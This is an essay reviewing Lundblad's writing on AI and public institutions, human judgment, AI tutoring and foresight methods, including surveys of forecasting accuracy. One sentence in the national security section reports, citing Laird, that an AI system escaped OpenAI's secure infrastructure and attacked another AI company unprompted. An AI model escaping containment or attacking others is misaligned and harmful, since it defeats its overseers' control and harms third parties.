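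Deadlock is likely only where the law is unclear, though. When a company has plainly failed to declare income, using more agents will not change what it owes, and the public benefits when the tax authority gets better at detecting this. The contest he describes is much more likely over complicated questions, such as how a multinational divides its profits between countries.

He also worries about a state with enough attention to punish every breach of the law. He argues that people accept laws partly because enforcement has gaps, and that without those gaps a citizen becomes "a subject". The discomfort is real, but the present gaps are unfair because people with good lawyers get away with more. A parliament that expected full enforcement could write tolerance into the law, with small margins for error and lower penalties, so that everyone benefits equally.

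Lundblad doubts the obvious remedies. Making people deliver planning objections in person would favour those with free time, although he wonders whether democracy may need that kind of human attention. A limit on tokens would be hard to police. Although he describes the problem as a threat to public institutions, he recommends only that governments watch for these races and ask in each case whether they can benefit from the extra attention.

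### National security

*The token race* ends with the claim that power is now "access to energy", because the side with more electricity can run more agents. If the same is true of countries, AI is a matter of national security. Lundblad had turned to that subject in 2025, with a talk on national sovereignty and AI on 26 June at Almedalen, Sweden's annual political festival, and issue 126, "The NatSec Shift", published on 6 July.

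Governments have since moved in the direction that title suggests. According to Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, AI companies and governments grew closer in 2025, especially in the United States, and many commercial companies are now willing to explore defence work. *AI Is a National Security Problem* (Laird, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US National Security Agency and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that cyber threats accelerated by AI were months away rather than years. Weeks later, Laird writes, an AI system escaped from OpenAI's secure infrastructure and attacked another AI company without anyone directing it to.

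Lundblad's token race describes computer security better than it describes planning objections. Attackers and defenders can both pay for agents to search the same software for flaws, and the side that searches harder has an advantage. But a defender who finds a flaw first can repair it permanently, which leaves one fewer for later attackers to find, so this race need not end in the deadlock he predicts for taxes. The danger is greatest for organisations such as small hospitals and councils, which run old software and cannot pay for the search or install repairs quickly.

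## Human judgment and the use of AI in foresight

In 2026, Lundblad set out the rule that people in a system should be paying attention, not merely present. The rule grew out of an earlier question about what human judgment adds when machines can decide faster. He tried to answer that question in *Human judgment and artificial intelligence*, published in Unpredictable Patterns in August 2025. Six months later, he published a book about using AI to prepare for the future while leaving the judgment to people.

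### Judgment as shaped randomness

The essay borrows from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which vast AIs called Minds run a civilisation. In Lundblad's reading, the Minds all settle on the same answer to a problem, and it may not be the best one. They are like climbers in fog who walk uphill and stop at the first summit, unaware of a higher one across the valley. A random step can get a climber off the smaller hill, and the Minds consult humans for a similar disturbance.

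A computer can easily get random numbers from a generator, but Lundblad suggests that people may offer a more useful kind of randomness. His idea, which he calls speculative, is that evolution may have shaped human randomness to help with decisions more than pure chance would. On this view, judgment is a kind of guessing adapted to our ancestors' surroundings.

Lundblad cited an experiment showing that people are bad at being random. In *Analysing Humanly Generated Random Number Sequences* (2012), Schulz, Schmalbach and colleagues asked 20 students in Kiel, Germany, to produce two series of 300 random digits from 1 to 9, at one digit a second. They then used the patterns in one series to predict the other. Their model guessed the next digit correctly up to 27 per cent of the time on average, against 11 per cent by chance, and up to 46 per cent for the most predictable student. Given two series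 from one student and one from another, it identified the other student's series in up to 88 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent by chance.

People's "random" choices therefore follow habits, some personal and others common, such as avoiding repeated digits. The experiment can't show that these habits are useful, because the students had no decision to get right. A habit that helps with one task can hurt in another. Someone looking for keys in ten drawers needs ten tries on average if she picks a drawer at random each time, but only 5.5 if she never opens the same drawer twice. But in a penalty shoot-out, a player who never repeats a shot makes the goalkeeper's job easier.

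This is a problem for Lundblad's example, because he imagines the Minds needing human help especially when they are at war with other Minds, and an enemy could learn the pattern. A machine that can predict human habits could probably imitate them too, and then it wouldn't need the humans.

A proper test would compare how well an AI system solves the same hard problems with suggestions from people, from a random generator and from a program that copies human habits. If people's suggestions worked best only because they knew something the system didn't, the result would support valuing their knowledge rather than randomness. Lundblad also argues, without relying on evolution, that human judgment should be preserved because people who stop making decisions lose some control over their own lives.

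### When a defendant might prefer an algorithm

Lundblad expects most people to prefer to be sentenced by a human judge rather than an algorithm, because a person could consider what was unusual about their case. He calls this preference a bias. He cites the legal scholar Orly Lobel for the view that a minority defendant, or one in a district with abnormal sentencing, might do better with an algorithm.

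Lobel's *The Law of AI for Good* proposes a right to an automated decision, which she calls "human-out-of-the-loop", to complement the right to a human decision. She objects that lawmakers demand perfection from AI when they should compare it with the people who decide now. Lobel's *Automation Rights* (2024) supports switching to automation where evidence has shown it to be the safest or most consistent way to reach agreed goals.

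Suppose a judge gives minority defendants 14 months for an offence and everyone else 10, while an algorithm gives everyone 12. If defendants can choose, the minority defendants will pick the algorithm and the others will keep the judge, so the gap falls from four months to two. The court would have to use the algorithm for everyone to remove the gap, and the judge would then exercise no judgment. An algorithm trained on that judge's past sentences might reproduce the original gap, which is why Lobel's demand for evidence matters.

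Lundblad accepts that evolution may have given people "a unique brand of human error and injustice" along with their useful instincts. He doesn't resolve the conflict this creates in his argument, which is that keeping judges in practice means defendants serve the extra months caused by judges' errors. In sentencing, fairness to the defendant matters more than the judge's practice.

### Counting the decisions people make

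Lundblad then tried to measure how much control people keep. If a society makes X decisions and people make Y of them, the human share is Y/X. A share of zero means people have lost their autonomy, while a share of one means they decide everything and give up the benefits of automation.

If people make 400 of 1,000 decisions, their share is 40 per cent. Suppose computers then start making 9,000 routine decisions that no person ever made, such as which data to keep in fast memory. People still make 400 decisions, but their share falls to 4 per cent of 10,000, so by this measure their autonomy has collapsed. The share can also stay the same when people lose autonomy, for example if managers stop choosing whom to hire and start choosing the colours of their slides.

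Lundblad saw that such a count was flawed. He concluded that researchers first need to establish what qualifies as a decision and which decisions matter, and he called for a taxonomy based on how societies actually make decisions. In the meantime, he suggested preserving "the sum total human judgment exercised today" as a measure of freedom.

That total has no unit, and today's level is an arbitrary target. A clerk who deciphers bad handwriting all day might be glad to use less judgment on it. The total could also stay constant while a few officials took over decisions that millions of people used to make for themselves. The taxonomy is the better proposal because people would have to say which decisions they want to keep.

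The same reasoning led him to reject human-in-the-loop designs. He wrote that they "merely create some moment" when a person is exposed to a decision, and that a right to intervene should not be the ideal. This is a fair criticism if the aim is to keep people in practice, since approving an answer takes less thought than working one out. But human review is also meant to stop harmful decisions, and a weak check may be better than none for that purpose.

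An office that decides benefit claims could serve both aims. Out of every 1,000 claims, it could pick 100 at random and have a caseworker decide them before seeing the software's answer. She would stay in practice, and a colleague could examine the cases where she and the software disagreed. The other 900 would still need some protection, such as a right of appeal to a person.

### Solomonic AI and the evidence on tutoring

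School is a safer place than court to practise judgment, because a student's bad ruling has no legal consequences. Lundblad contrasts two kinds of AI tutor. A "Socratic" tutor keeps asking questions until the student understands. He thinks this suits factual subjects but not ethics or politics, because Socrates' questioning in Plato's early dialogues ends in puzzlement, while students eventually have to decide something. His alternative is "Solomonic AI", which has the student act as a judge and settle a dispute.

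For example, a river is running low in a drought. The AI speaks first for a farmer whose crop will die without water, then for a downstream village that needs it for drinking. The student can question both sides but must rule by the end of the lesson and give her reasons. The AI could then change one fact, perhaps by giving the village a second well, and ask whether her ruling still stands.

Recent trials of AI tutors covered maths, reading and programming, where answers are mostly right or wrong, so they don't test this idea directly, but they do give reasons to keep expectations low. *One Click Away* describes a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where randomly assigned students used an AI tutor called Khanmigo in daily remedial maths sessions. The researchers set it to coach students rather than give them answers. Assignment to Khanmigo raised students' maths results by 1.3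 national percentile ranks a term, roughly like moving up one place in a group of 100. The gains were similar to those from practice on Khan Academy, the website that Khanmigo belongs to, so the AI's coaching may have added little.

*Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials in which nearly half of the primary school pupils who were meant to use an AI reading tutor on their own never opened it, even though they had lesson time for it. Those who used it averaged two to five minutes a week. Encouragement from an adult added one to four minutes.

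FutureEd reports better results from two trials of AI in live maths tutoring by chat. In one, which Google and Eedi Labs ran with 165 students aged 13 to 15, a human tutor approved or edited the AI's replies before students saw them. Lundblad wanted to abandon this design, known as a human in the loop, but it makes sense here because the tutor's job is to protect students from bad teaching, and the students still do the thinking.

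A student's progress would also be harder to measure with a Solomonic tutor. The Hechinger Report describes a programming tutor that picks each student's next problem based on her answers, her revisions and the quality of her conversation with the chatbot, but a dispute about water has no answer key. Researchers could test whether Solomonic AI works by asking students to decide new disputes without any AI. Markers who didn't know which students had used the tutor could then check whether each ruling answered the losing side's strongest point.

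### The methods in The Future Habit

Lundblad and Skelton, in *The Future Habit*, apply the idea of practice to planning. The book came out on 26 February 2026, and its publisher describes the future as something "we practise" and not something we predict. Skelton (2026), in *Introducing The Future Habit*, picks out four techniques:

- **Scenario planning:** People describe several plausible futures and test a decision against each.
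- **Pre-mortem:** They imagine that a project has already failed and work out why.
- **Wargaming:** They act out a crisis to see how their organisation really behaves under pressure.
- **AI-driven simulation:** They build a computer model of possible futures and update it as conditions change.

Suppose an education ministry wants an AI tutor for its 500 schools. It could sign a five-year contract at $20,000 per school per year, or run a one-year trial in 50 schools at $24,000 each and then decide whether to buy the tutor for all 500 for the remaining four years. Officials don't know whether pupils will use the tutor or whether its price will halve after the first year, which gives them four scenarios.

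| Scenario | Cost of five-year contract | Cost of trial, then decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils use it, price holds | $50m | $41.2m, but 450 schools wait a year |
| Pupils use it, price halves | $50m | $21.2m, but 450 schools wait a year |
| Few pupils use it, price holds | $50m, mostly wasted | $1.2m |
| Few pupils use it, price halves | $50m, mostly wasted | $1.2m |

The trial looks much better in three of the four scenarios, but the scenarios aren't necessarily equally likely. If officials were almost certain that pupils would use the tutor and the price would hold, the contract would cost about as much as the trial for each year of use in a school, and every school could start at once. The table shows which conditions each option depends on, but the ministry still needs a forecast of how likely those conditions are to decide which option is better.

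Suppose the ministry chooses the trial and holds a pre-mortem. Officials imagine that two years have passed and the trial misled them. Each writes down a reason before anyone speaks, so that junior staff don't just agree with the minister. One writes that half the pupils never logged in, another that the trial schools had volunteered and had unusually keen teachers, and a third that nobody had agreed what result would justify buying the tutor. The ministry then picks the schools at random, pays for an adult in each room, and decides in advance how much use and improvement it needs to see.

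These changes meet Skelton's test of good foresight, which is that it affects decisions and people return to it as conditions change. Foresight is bad when an interesting workshop leads only to a report that nobody uses.

A wargame would reveal different problems. Staff might act out a leak of pupils' conversations and discover that nobody had the authority to switch the tutor off. A simulation could revise the expected cost each month using log-in figures, although its results would depend on the ministry's assumptions about pupils' behaviour.

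AI could help with all four techniques. Skelton wants it to suggest possibilities and analyse data while people supply the judgment. A basic language model makes it cheaper to get help finding and reading public information, but it doesn't contain the private data that large investors also pay for. Skelton therefore goes too far when he writes that a smartphone and a basic language model give anyone the kind of data that only hedge funds or multinationals used to have.

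In April 2026, Lundblad, by then an independent writer, described AI in the abstract for his online seminar at Politecnico di Torino as "more than anything" a technology that augments learning, including learning about the future. He proposed using it to update scenario planning, predictions, pre-mortems and "narrative futures", which explore possible futures through stories. He said this would make foresight more accessible and more useful.

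### What foresight experts report

The best available check on those two claims is a survey of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries, carried out with the OECD and published in the World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025). Two-thirds used AI in their work. Of those, 69 per cent used it to analyse trends and 63 per cent to develop scenarios.

The claim that AI is "useful" is fairly well supported. According to the World Economic Forum, 43 per cent of experts with experience of AI found it highly useful or essential, and another 47 per cent found it moderately useful. Among those who hadn't used it, the figures were 16 and 33 per cent. Experience may have changed people's minds, but those who expected little from AI may also never have tried it. The usual benefit was speed. AI made simple research tasks about 10 to 15 per cent faster, which would save four to six hours on a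 40-hour project. Some users then lost time checking where the AI's statements came from.

The claim that AI makes foresight more "accessible" has less support. Only 4 per cent of the experts surveyed named help for beginners as a benefit, though experts are poor judges of what beginners need. According to the survey report, wider access could also backfire, because poor AI-assisted work might make decision-makers trust foresight less.

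The most common doubt, raised by 30 per cent, was that AI's output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Respondents also said that AI relies on existing knowledge and struggles to spot unlikely events and disruptions. This is a serious weakness for scenario planning, which is meant to prepare people for futures they wouldn't otherwise consider.

Several respondents worried about losing their own skills. The World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025) describes a temptation to "outsource judgement to algorithms trained on yesterday's knowledge". Lundblad's essay on judgment suggests a remedy that his foresight method could adopt. The ministry's officials could write their own scenarios before asking an AI what they had missed.

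The survey collected opinions, mostly from people in established foresight networks. It did not compare the decisions that organisations made with and without AI, so it can't show that AI-assisted foresight leads to better decisions.

### How well people have forecast AI

Forecasts are easier to score than scenarios because they can be clearly wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the public. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were a little too optimistic.

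The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the kind that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

Todd himself forecast that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94 per cent by September. Todd blames the error on assuming that progress might fall back to its older, slower rate, and on reading the scores as if they rose by equal steps. If a score doubles from 2 to 4 per cent in one period, adding two points each period gives a forecast of 10 per cent after three more periods, while continuing to double gives 32 per cent.

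Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found, however, that the median forecasts in its survey were mostly close. Forecasters expected a score of 40 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7. But they missed by 20 points on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. According to Todd, most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

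This record supports the case in *The Future Habit* for making forecasts regularly and checking them, since Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards. It also exposes a danger in another part of the work, because a team that built its scenarios from expert opinion in December 2024 would probably have left out what happened in mathematics, and an AI trained on the same opinions might have too. Teams should therefore include at least one future that arrives much sooner than the experts expect, and decide in advance what they would do if it came.

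### Lundblad's own forecast for 2050

While he worked at Google, Lundblad wrote a long-range forecast for *Trendspaning* (Ludvigsson, Lundblad and Iwarson, 2013), a report for the Swedish think tank Timbro in which all three wrote about the world in 2050. Lundblad wrote about technology, and according to a footnote, the views were his own and not his employer's.

His first claim was that the world would become software. He argued that sensors and databases turn places, bodies and habits into data that people can program, just as the invention of the saw turned forests into timber. This was broadly right, but so general that it could hardly have been wrong.

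Lundblad's second, riskier claim was that AI would "explode" by 2050, but quietly, because researchers were building separate programs for separate tasks. He thought it would be much harder to build an intelligence that connected different kinds of knowledge. He correctly predicted the explosion but not its form. General-purpose models now work across many subjects, and the growth has been far from quiet. According to Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026.

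He also expected AI to strengthen human work more than replace it, and he imagined a patient with 100 times as many doctors, 99 per cent of them software. It is too early to judge that prediction, which has 24 years left. The foresight experts mostly agreed with him about their own profession, although 18 per cent of those who had used AI expected it to reduce their role.

His third claim was that society would become more complex faster than people could adapt, so governments could never fully plan it. He admitted in a footnote that this complexity was hard to measure, and without a measure nobody can tell whether the prediction was right.

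The 2013 chapter described one future and gave no probabilities. Under the methods Lundblad later taught, the chapter would have included at least one more scenario, in which general-purpose AI arrived early. A school system that relied on the chapter would have prepared to buy a separate program for each subject and would have had no plan for a single model that could do the homework in all of them.
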